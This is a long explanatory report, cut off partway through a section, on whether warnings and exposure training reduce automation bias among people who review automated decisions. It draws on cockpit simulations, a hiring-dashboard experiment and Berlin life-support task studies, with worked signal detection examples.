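# Does training reduce automation bias in people who review automated decisions?

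## What is automation bias, and what would count as reducing it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking the available evidence. Psychologists described it in the 1990s among people flying simulated aircraft, and researchers have since found it in radiologists reading mammograms and medical students writing electronic prescriptions. In an early simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist (recounted in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 2026).

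The problem has spread with the practice of having a person review decisions first made by software. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for such oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that overseers can miss wrong outputs, fail to intervene, and introduce errors and biases of their own. Many organisations will think first of training, such as a warning about the bias, practice on cases where the system fails, or a briefing on its error rate. Whether any of this works depends on what it is meant to change. That could be the reviewer's opinion of the system, their habit of checking, the number of mistakes they catch, or the quality of the final decisions, and these can move in opposite directions.

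### Errors of commission and omission

A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A writer using a spelling checker can make both. She makes a commission error when she accepts a suggested correction that turns a colleague's surname into a common noun, and an omission error when she overlooks "their" where she meant "there" because the checker didn't underline it.

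Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer reviewing an application from a small business whose income is irregular but legitimate. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the data behind the score underrepresent people in the gig economy, but defers to the label because the system has generally predicted well. If the label is wrong, the officer has made a commission error. An omission error might occur if the system failed to flag a doctored bank statement and the officer approved the loan without opening the attachment.

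Jovchevski and colleagues call it strong automation bias when someone defers despite having contrary evidence in mind, as the loan officer did, and weak automation bias when someone never looks at the evidence, like the person who never opens the attachment. Both terms apply only if someone with the expertise of the role could have recognised the contrary evidence with proper effort. A reviewer who had no such evidence, or whose workload made it impractical to examine, made a mistake but was not biased. This concept is narrower than everyday usage suggests, and it implies a limit on training, which can teach reviewers to look for contrary evidence but cannot supply missing documents or the time to read them.

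Authors do not always distinguish complacency from automation bias. In this report, complacency means checking an automated system less than the task requires, whether or not an error results. A complacent reviewer may cause no harm for a year if the system makes no mistakes in that time.

Besides accepting wrong advice (overreliance), people also reject correct advice (under-reliance). Some people discount a system heavily after seeing it fail, even when it outperforms them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Any training that makes reviewers more suspicious risks replacing overreliance with under-reliance.

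### The same task with and without an aid

People also miss things when they work without automation, so a missed alarm does not by itself show that automation was to blame. To distinguish misses caused by automation from ordinary ones, Skitka gave 80 undergraduates the same simulated flying task and gave half of them an automated monitoring aid. She described the experiment in *Automation*, her 1998 report to NASA's Ames Research Center.

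Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. Throughout each trial, the student used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. The student also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and respond whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. Students in the aided group saw on-screen messages that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that required action, which made it 94% reliable as an alarm. On six other occasions, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

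The students knew about these weaknesses in general terms. Skitka told the aided group that the aid could miss events and give faulty directives, but that the other instruments were always accurate. When she asked afterwards, they all remembered that the instruments could be trusted.

On the six events without a prompt, which were identical for both groups, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (roughly 41%) and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for the aided group here, but her mean of 2.44 misses out of six gives 59%.) The unaided students caught nearly every event, so the aided students' misses can't be explained by the events being hard to see. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six. This second result has no comparison group because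 the unaided students received no directives, but a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each of the six was wrong.

The aid still improved performance overall. On the 88 events that it handled properly, the aided students made 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students made 71.85. Over all 100 events, the totals were 88.67 and 83.68. An employer who looked only at the totals would have kept the aid and missed that the mistakes were concentrated in the cases where a human monitor was supposed to help. The participants were students earning course credit, and nobody's safety was at stake, so the effect may be a different size in professionals. But the design does establish that an aid can cause people to miss events they would otherwise have noticed.

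### Why people stop checking

Researchers have proposed three causes of automation bias: people try to save effort, they believe the machine is more capable than they are, and they share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague.

The effort account goes back to Mosier, Skitka and their co-workers, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Reading one message takes less attention than reading four gauges, so people rely on the message instead. On this account, a reviewer can show automation bias without thinking highly of the system.

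Other experiments provide evidence that people often do think highly of automated aids. In a study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. In a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's record. Among those who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labeled "AI". The same advice labeled as a human expert's had no significant effect.

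These two accounts may describe different stages of a decision. Skitka's group found that belief in the authority of computers strongly predicted compliance when all the contrary information was visible, but only weakly when participants had to look for it. Effort may therefore determine whether people look, while belief determines which source they trust after looking. If so, a lecture on the system's weaknesses could correct a reviewer's beliefs without making the reviewer more willing to put in the effort of opening the file.

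The idea of shared responsibility draws on research on social loafing, the tendency to put less work into a group task than into one's own. In one experiment, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. An automated aid might have the same effect as a second watcher. In Skitka's aided group, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This evidence is only suggestive, because the students answered the questionnaire after the task, and someone who had relied on the aid for an hour would naturally report having done so.

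Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined these ideas in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which presents a model centred on attention. In their model, traits of the person, demands of the situation and properties of the automation jointly determine how much attention the person gives the raw evidence. With too little attention, the person samples the evidence less often or looks at it without taking it in. This does no harm while the system is right, so the habit grows stronger. When the system is wrong, the same lack of attention leads to an omission error if the system was silent and a commission error if it gave bad advice. Experiencing a failure restores attention, at least for a time.

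The model explains why complacency and automation bias often occur together, and why intelligence or goodwill offers little protection against them. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in novices and experts. They linked complacency to having other tasks compete for attention, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

### When not checking is the sensible choice

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray thought that much of this research blamed people unfairly. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is to blame the operator for failing to detect signals (the passage appears in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). They argued that attention is limited, so a sensible person gives little of it to a source that rarely fails. Someone who checks every instrument at the ideal rate will still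 miss an occasional failure of the most reliable one, so a miss doesn't show whether the person was diligent.

Whether a check is worth making depends on how often the system errs. Suppose a check costs £1 of the reviewer's time and always finds an error if there is one, and an uncaught error costs £200. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, the average check saves 20 pence, which is less than it costs. If the system errs once in 20 cases, the average check saves £10. Checking breaks even at one error in 200 cases.

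Some data support Moray. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the ideal way to divide attention in a flight simulation and penalizes departures from it. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable incurred higher penalties. But they became more efficient over time, which fits badly with the idea that they were growing complacent.

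Skitka's results suggest otherwise, although she did not design the experiment to test this. If her aided students had been sensibly moving attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked better than the unaided group. Their tracking did not differ significantly, and both groups reported the same effort. A defender of Moray could answer that the aided students scored higher overall, so relying on the aid helped on balance. That answer is more convincing for the silent alarms than for the wrong directives, because those directives had already drawn attention to the right instrument and one look would have been enough to catch the error.

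The arithmetic also depends on whose losses are counted. In the loan office, checking takes up the reviewer's time, while a missed error means the applicant is refused a loan. A reviewer can therefore check as often as is worthwhile for the reviewer and still check too little for the purpose of the job. Complacency has to be judged against the amount of checking that the task requires. To show it, researchers must set that standard in advance and record what people actually looked at, because a count of missed errors alone doesn't show how much they checked.

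### Trust, checking, detection and accuracy

Studies of training report at least four kinds of outcome, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Trust ratings are the cheapest to collect. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separate trust, which is a psychological state, from reliance, which is something a person does. Time pressure, workload and the wish to avoid risk all come between the two. Skitka's aided students show how wide the gap can be. They estimated that the aid was right about 81 or 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated it, and then followed almost two-thirds of its wrong directives. A training course could push trust ratings lower still and change nothing about the decisions. (Within the group, opinion did have some bearing: students who thought the aid gave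 more bad directives made fewer errors, according to the correlations in Skitka's table, though her summary of them states the reverse.)

Checking behaviour is the measure closest to the definition of automation bias. Researchers can log whether a reviewer opens the source document, which instruments the reviewer consults and for how long. More checking is encouraging, but it does not show that reviewers catch more errors, since people can look directly at contradictory evidence and miss what it means.

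The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. Measuring it requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Nobody has that list in daily work, so experimenters or employers place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among ordinary cases. Many studies use an easier measure, such as how often people agree with the system. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement does not distinguish people who deferred from people who reached the same answer by themselves. Counting how often people abandon their own first answer is better, but it does not separate good changes of mind from bad ones. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance and switched from their own earlier assessment to the AI's figure 67 times. The switch improved the estimate in 29 of those cases and worsened it in 38. Training that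 halved the number of switches could easily have removed as many good ones as bad.

Final accuracy measures how often the person and system together reach the right decision. This is what the loan applicant cares about, but it depends heavily on how good the system is, so it can hide a poor reviewer, as the totals in Skitka's experiment did. Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as a less demanding goal than what they call synergy, where person and system together do better than either would alone. A reviewer can catch many errors and still fall short of synergy by wrongly changing too many correct outputs.

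### Sensitivity and the threshold for rejecting advice

The false rejection rate measures that last possibility. It is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. A detection rate is close to meaningless without it, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory offers a way to read the two rates together. It assumes that every output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer has to draw a line somewhere and reject whatever lies beyond it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. It expresses how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold is the place where the reviewer draws the line. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*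 (2026), which applies the theory to the decisions of language models, gives the standard formulas. For a reviewer they become:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d' of 0. The value c measures the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an output, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

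In an invented example, a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Before training, a reviewer catches 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly overturns 10 of the 950 correct decisions. The reviewer misses 30 errors and adds 10, leaving 40 wrong decisions after review. The detection rate is 40% and the false rejection rate is about 1.05%, so d' is −0.25 − (−2.31), or about 2.05.

After training, the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors. The detection rate has risen from 40% to 60%, and a study that measured only detection would report a success. But the reviewer now also overturns 100 correct decisions. The total is 120 errors, made up of 20 missed and 100 new ones, and d' has dropped to about 1.5. The table compares these figures with three other cases: no reviewer, a reviewer who reaches 60% purely by lowering the threshold, and one who reaches it through better judgement.

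| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Correct outputs overturned (of 950) | Final errors | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, every output accepted | 0 | 0 | 50 | – | – |
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 40 | 2.05 | 1.28 |
| After training | 30 | 100 | 120 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Old sensitivity, lower threshold | 30 | 34 | 54 | 2.05 | 0.77 |
| Higher sensitivity, no added false rejections | 30 | 10 | 30 | 2.56 | 1.03 |

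Using the trained reviewer does more than twice as much damage as having no reviewer. Even the reviewer whose judgement stayed the same but who became readier to reject ends up with more errors than before, 54 instead of 40. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small rise in the false rejection rate affects many cases.

Some errors do more harm than others. After training, reviewers caught ten more errors but made 90 more false rejections. That could be worthwhile where a missed error does more than nine times as much harm as a needless reversal, as it might in cancer screening. Even then, reviewers with their old level of judgement could have caught the same ten errors with only about 24 extra false rejections, by lowering their threshold for rejecting a decision.

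Real reviewers can also combine a high detection rate with weak judgement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. When people's own first answer conflicted with the AI's, they rejected wrong advice in 80% of cases but adopted correct advice in only 34%. Those pooled rates give a d' of about 0.43 for the cases of disagreement, which is not far from guessing. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling good advice from bad and, on the whole, rely on advice too little. For people like these, training that only raised suspicion would move the threshold even further towards rejecting advice.

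Estimating d' takes more data than many experiments collect. With six wrong directives per person, as in Skitka's study, catching one more raises a person's detection rate by 17 percentage points. The students who followed all six have a detection rate of zero, for which z has no finite value. Skitka also counted correct responses to routine events without separating the directives that students refused from those they were too slow to carry out. Her data therefore show how often people followed wrong directives, but not how well they could tell good directives from bad ones.

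## Do warnings about automation bias change how reviewers behave?

A warning is the cheapest training an employer can give, since it takes only a line on a login screen or a few minutes of an induction course. It may tell reviewers that the system can err, instruct them to verify its output, or explain that people tend to defer to automated aids, both by following wrong advice and by overlooking whatever the aid leaves out. These messages call for different responses. Reviewers who accept that the system can err still have to decide to check it, and those told to check may do so only as a formality.

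### Three messages in a simulated cockpit

The students in Skitka's experiment described earlier knew that their aid could err but still followed almost two-thirds of its wrong directives, so knowing this was not enough to prevent automation bias. In a second experiment in the same 1998 report, Skitka again told everyone that the aid could err, but varied the rest of the message.

The participants were 144 undergraduates. Of these, 48 flew the simulated task alone and 96 flew in 48 pairs, for a total of 96 crews. In the pairs, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and worked through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

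Skitka told some crews that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told others that they must. The remaining crews got a short lesson on automation bias. The lesson covered people's over-reliance on automated aids, omission and commission errors, and how to prevent both kinds of error by watching the instruments even when the aid is silent and verifying every directive. Separately, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

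| Message | Wrong directives followed (mean, of 6) | Standard deviation | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 1.61 | 64% |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 2.12 | 55% |
| Lesson on automation bias, plus "verify" | 2.59 | 1.72 | 43% |

The lesson reduced commission errors but had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all crews. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor having a second person in the crew had a significant effect on either kind of error.

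The statistics behind the main result need correcting. Skitka reports an F (the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them) of 12.80, but her means and standard deviations, with 32 crews in each group, give about 3.8 (12.6 divided by 3.35). The numerator is so close to 12.80 that someone may have copied it in place of the ratio. An F of 3.8 is still significant at the usual threshold, with a p-value of about 0.03. The lesson group's advantage of 1.25 errors over the "can verify" group also remains significant. Its advantage of 0.72 errors over the "must verify" group is not significant, although Skitka reports that it is.

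The students who learned about automation bias were also told to verify, so only a comparison with the "must verify" group can isolate the effect of knowing about the bias. That comparison is inconclusive on the corrected figures. The group averages fall in the order one would expect if the instruction and the lesson each helped a little, but the only firm result is that students who received both did better than those who were told they could check.

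The lesson group detected 57% of wrong directives, compared with 36% for the "can verify" group. Skitka did not report how many correct directives each group refused, so the lesson could have improved people's judgement or only made them more willing to refuse any directive.

### The same question among airline pilots

In 2001, Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues published a companion experiment with 48 airline pilots in two-person crews. They reported that automation bias persisted despite display prompts and explicit training to verify the automation. They claimed a benefit from the lesson on automation bias only for the students. The best predictors of the pilots' performance were how they had done on a control leg of the flight and how important the event was.

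One event was a false report of an engine fire. The researchers had previously found that pilots who responded to such a report later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. They called this phantom memory, and it appeared again in the two-person crews.

The pilot experiment is too small to show that warnings work on novices but fail on professionals. It had 24 crews, or eight for each of the three messages if divided evenly. With groups of that size, an effect needs to be about 1.5 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The lesson's effect on the students' commission errors was about 0.7 standard deviations, so the experiment would probably have missed an equal effect on the pilots.

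### Does the evidence show that training cannot work?

Published summaries of this research contradict one another. The abstract of a 1998 conference paper on the two crew experiments states that training about automation bias reduced omission errors in students. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) states that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

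The first contradiction is easy to settle because Skitka's report to NASA lists the group means under commission errors, repeats the finding in its discussion, and matches the 2000 journal article. The conference abstract probably swapped the two terms or relied on an analysis that the researchers later revised.

Parasuraman and Manzey's verdict is true if "prevented" means "eliminated". After the lesson, students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. But a manager deciding whether to pay for training would probably take the verdict to mean that training does nothing, which the student experiment contradicts for commission errors.

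The study could have missed a substantial effect of the lesson on omission errors. Crews made an average of 1.85 such errors, with a standard deviation of 1.81. With 32 crews per group, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 errors, which is more than two-thirds of the average. Skitka did not report the mean for each message, so readers cannot tell whether crews given the lesson made somewhat fewer omission errors or somewhat more.

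The training was also minimal. Students received spoken instructions and a demonstration, then practised for five minutes before starting. If the verdict rests on these two experiments, they can support a narrower one: a brief lesson does not eliminate automation bias, it probably reduces commission errors among novices, and its effect on omission errors and on professionals is unknown.

### Warning people who select job applicants

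Two decades later, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested warnings on a task much closer to the office work that oversight laws address. The 93 participants, in Austria, acted as human resources staff. Nine in ten were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and ten participants had some experience in human resources. Each had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants for head of marketing, and then did the same for manager of a psychosocial facility.

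Kupfer and colleagues showed participants a dashboard of applicant ratings, which they presented as an automated assessment, and planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could not see these errors on the opening screen, which showed the ratings and a few keywords. To find them, they had to open an applicant's own pages, which had an overview, then more detail on education, abilities and personality, and then a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

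The control group learned only how the dashboard worked. The warned group also read how the AI had calculated its ratings, that such systems might make errors, and that it was essential to verify the ratings before deciding. Another group read about Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits decisions based solely on automated processing. Participants in this group also read that they were responsible for the choice, were obliged to verify the ratings, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. In each group, about half the participants saw a single matching score for every applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The format of the ratings did not change the effects of the instructions.

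The table gives group averages. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

| Measure | Control (28 people) | Warned of errors (33) | Told of responsibility (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, first task | 27 | 36 | 24 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second task | 15 | 32* | 18 |
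| Correct choices out of 5, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking, but the reminder of responsibility did not increase checking on any measure that Kupfer and colleagues logged. They suggest that people in an experiment expect someone to evaluate them anyway, so the control group may have felt responsible too.

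The evidence for an increase in checking is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared time, clicks and pages at three levels of the dashboard in two tasks, and the warned group scored significantly higher on four of the 18 measures. Three of those four describe the same behaviour, reading chatbot transcripts in the second task. Kupfer and colleagues write that the warned group tended to score higher on all indicators at all levels, but in their table it spent less time on the applicants' overview pages in the first task, an average of 121 seconds against 234 in the control group. A gap that wide should be significant in an ordinary test, yet the researchers report no significant difference in time, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

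Some of the extra effort that the warning produced went into reading transcripts, which was unlikely to help. The transcripts did not reveal the planted errors, and time spent on them had no significant correlation with correct choices. The number of detail pages a person opened did correlate with correct choices, at 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second.

### More checking without better choices

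The warned group did not choose significantly better applicants in either task, possibly because the choice was too easy. Every group averaged more than four correct applicants out of five, which Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge left little room for improvement.

The experiment was also too small to show whether the extra checking improved choices. In the first task, the warning raised the number of detail pages participants opened by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If opening more pages were the entire reason that diligent participants chose better, that increase should have raised the average score by about a quarter of an applicant, and the actual difference was 0.29. But with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 or more. The first result is therefore compatible both with a warning that worked through better checking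 and with one that had no effect on scores. In the second task, the same reasoning predicts a gain of about 0.14, but the warned group scored 0.07 lower than the control group.

The correlation may arise because capable or careful people both open more pages and choose better. If so, pushing others to open more pages would not make them choose as well. Kupfer and colleagues adjusted their analysis of checking for self-reported conscientiousness and interest in technology, but not for skill at judging applicants. Comparing people randomly assigned to different messages is a better test of whether a warning improves decisions, and so far it has not shown that one does.

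Participants in the warned group did rate their decisions more highly, but that doesn't necessarily mean they thought they had picked better applicants. Two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. People who had opened more pages could truthfully give themselves higher scores on those questions. Higher self-ratings could be a hazard in real oversight, where someone who feels thorough may defend a wrong decision more firmly.

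The experiments with students and applicants suggest that a bare order to verify does little. Skitka's "must verify" group did not follow significantly fewer wrong directives than the group with permission to check. The responsibility group in *Check the box!* read that the law obliged them to verify, but checked no more than the control group. The two messages that had some effect both gave people a reason to verify. People were told either that errors occur in systems like the one they were using or that people like them tend to overlook errors. This pattern comes from two small studies, and neither tested it by comparing a reason with an order while keeping everything else the same.

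### Why a warning may fail

Warnings may fail because reviewers usually hear them at the start of a job and have nothing to remind them when an error appears an hour or a month later, looking like every other case. Skitka's experiment partly tested this explanation by showing students a "Verify" prompt at the moment of decision, and the prompt did not help. However, it appeared with correct and wrong directives alike, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt and could easily learn to ignore it. The result counts against constant reminders, but the experiment did not test whether a reminder would work if it appeared only in doubtful cases.

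The timing problem is worse for omission errors, because a prompt cannot accompany a message that the aid never sends. A wrong directive draws attention to a particular instrument, so a student who remembers the lesson can check it with one glance. To catch an event the aid misses, the student has to scan all the gauges and the map throughout the flight while keeping the joystick on target. This may be why the lesson reduced commission errors but had no detectable effect on omission errors, though with so few crews the difference could also be due to chance.

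People may also believe the warning but think it doesn't apply to them. Psychologists call the tendency to see biases more readily in others than in oneself the bias blind spot. A reviewer could agree that colleagues approve decisions without checking them, yet believe that he considers his own approvals carefully. Phantom memory would make this easier, since a pilot who remembers seeing signs of fire has no reason to think he followed the computer blindly. Neither Skitka's experiment nor that of Kupfer and colleagues tested this idea. Researchers could ask participants before the task how prone they and their peers are to automation bias, then see whether the warning works better on those who consider themselves prone to it.

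A more practical problem is that reviewers may lack the skill to act on a warning, which tells them to look but not where to look or what an error would look like. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, advised the US Federal Aviation Administration on training pilots for more automated flight decks. They recommended teaching pilots how the systems function, so that they can identify all the information they need, and teaching them strategies for gathering it. They also cautioned that the rapid pattern recognition experienced pilots rely on may be ineffective or even counterproductive with electronic data, which require slower analysis. If they are right, an expert could take a warning seriously, check the data and still miss the error.

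How much this explanation accounts for depends on the task. It cannot account for most of the errors in Skitka's simulation, because reading a gauge took no expertise and the unaided students in her earlier experiment caught nearly every event of the kind that the aided students missed. Choosing applicants takes more expertise, and the warned group in that experiment spent extra time on the transcripts, as one would expect of people who know they should check but don't know where errors are likely to be. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody in either experiment received both a warning and instruction in how to find errors. Kupfer and colleagues suspect that experiencing a system's failures affects behaviour more than hearing about them, and studies of exposure training have used warned groups as controls to test this.

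Reviewers may also lack the time to act on a warning. The ten-minute limit in *Check the box!* does not seem to have been the main constraint, since the average times for the different levels of the dashboard add up to between six and eight minutes. Skitka's crews had less time to spare, because a gauge that entered its red zone reset after ten seconds if nobody responded, and the tracking task never paused. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, but the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Neither experiment gave the same warning to people with more and less time, so how much a heavy caseload weakens a warning remains untested.

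## Does seeing the system fail during training work better than being told it can fail?

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology spent several years testing whether failures teach more than warnings, long before Kupfer and colleagues suggested it. They used exposure training, in which trainees encounter real or staged system errors during practice. The researchers told all participants that the automated aid could fail and that they should check it, but only some participants saw it fail before the test. The experiments therefore show what exposure adds to a warning, but not the effect of the warning alone, because every participant received one.

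### The life-support task

Participants supervise the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. Five subsystems keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure and other conditions within set limits, and normally run by themselves. Occasionally a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor breaks. The participant must work out the cause and send the matching repair order, which takes 60 seconds to carry out. A wrong order leaves the fault in place.

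A program called AFIRA raises an alarm when something goes wrong and names the fault. Participants can check both the alarm and the diagnosis against the raw readings, which include tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which readings each participant opened before making a decision. Participants also have to note a reading once a minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, which leaves them less time for checking.

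Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that two to four readings are enough to confirm most faults. One false diagnosis in their experiments implied that nitrogen was flowing at its normal rate, but the flow meter showed a much lower rate. Participants spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before working with the aid. Unlike the people choosing job applicants in *Check the box!*, they had learned where an error would show up.

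### Practice with false diagnoses

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used a diagnostic aid, and some of them saw it give false diagnoses during training. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail, though their checking was still incomplete. When the aid gave a false diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it, according to Manzey and colleagues. That is too few to show whether seeing failures in training prevented errors. If the two groups were of equal size, only a split of five to none would have been statistically significant.

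In an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, trainees who had seen false diagnoses opened more readings than the warned group when the aid proposed a diagnosis, but not when it proposed none. They had learned that a diagnosis could be wrong, but they still behaved as if all was well whenever the aid gave no diagnosis.

### Practice with missed alarms

That finding came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried the reverse in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), exposing trainees to missed alarms but keeping every diagnosis correct.

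The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the procedure. Each student dealt with ten faults during an hour of practice with the aid. For about half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults. For the others, it caught them all. Students listed every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the list every 20 minutes so that nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

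The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the fault at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
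| Failed to notice the fault at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings opened before acting on a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The last two rows give the overall figure for both groups, because Bahner and colleagues found no difference between them.

The exposed students opened about a third more readings than the warned students while the aid was silent, a difference that is barely significant (F was 4.37, and the threshold is about 4.32). The evidence for the gap at the first missed alarm is firmer. The percentages fit 8 of 10 warned students and 2 of 11 exposed students, which leaves 2 of the 23 students unaccounted for. Even on the least favourable assumption about those two, the gap would still be significant (p is about 0.04).

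It is less clear that extra checking was the reason. Students who noticed the fault at the first missed alarm had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than students who overlooked it. The exposed students may have paid closer attention to the readings they opened, or the sample may have been too small to show the link.

By the second missed alarm, the warned group had caught up with the exposed group. The exposed group did equally well on both faults, which suggests that the second was no easier to spot. The warned students had apparently learned almost as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. This is an example of the first-failure effect, in which people cope worst with the first failure after a system has been working reliably.

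Exposure training may then help mainly because trainees first see the system fail when it harms nobody. This matters more for a radiologist, whose first missed error could be a patient's tumour, than for a clerk who overlooks a duplicate payment and can ask for the money back.

### Protection against one kind of failure

The aid gave its false diagnosis right after the second missed alarm. By then it had missed two faults in every student's session, and the exposed students had seen it miss two more in training. About 17 of the 23 still accepted the diagnosis, in nearly equal numbers from each group.

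Both groups made the same number of errors, but with only 11 or 12 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of 30 percentage points. How much the students checked is better evidence. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about the same share of the readings relevant to the diagnosis, so exposure to missed alarms had not changed how much they checked. Checking mattered for this error, since students who later followed the false diagnosis had opened only 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught it.

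Bahner and colleagues see this as partly good news, because it means people can judge separately what a machine does well and what it does badly. Earlier work by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had suggested that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. If it doesn't, trainees can become wary of a weak function and still trust a strong one. The drawback is that trainers have to stage failures of every function that matters. In a bank, practice on applicants whom the software wrongly scored as high-risk might not help a loan officer spot a forged statement that the software had failed to flag.

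A later experiment tested people a week after training, a more realistic interval. Participants had trained with an aid that was reliable, one that tended to misdiagnose faults, or one that tended to miss them. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when they were given a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

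Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, also found that wrong advice did more harm than missing advice. They let people get used to a perfect aid in a process-control simulation, then either withdrew its advice or made the advice wrong. People who lost the advice took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much further with wrong advice. This comparison differs slightly from the Berlin one, because a person who gets no advice on a known problem can see that it is missing, while nothing draws attention to an alarm that never sounds. Still, if a course has time for only one kind of staged failure, these results favour wrong advice, unless a missed alarm would do much more harm in that job.

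### One early failure followed by reliable service

Real systems usually work well for a long time between failures, so Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) varied how much reliable service followed a failure. Theirs was the largest of these Berlin experiments, with 88 engineering students, and they reported it again in the 2012 paper.

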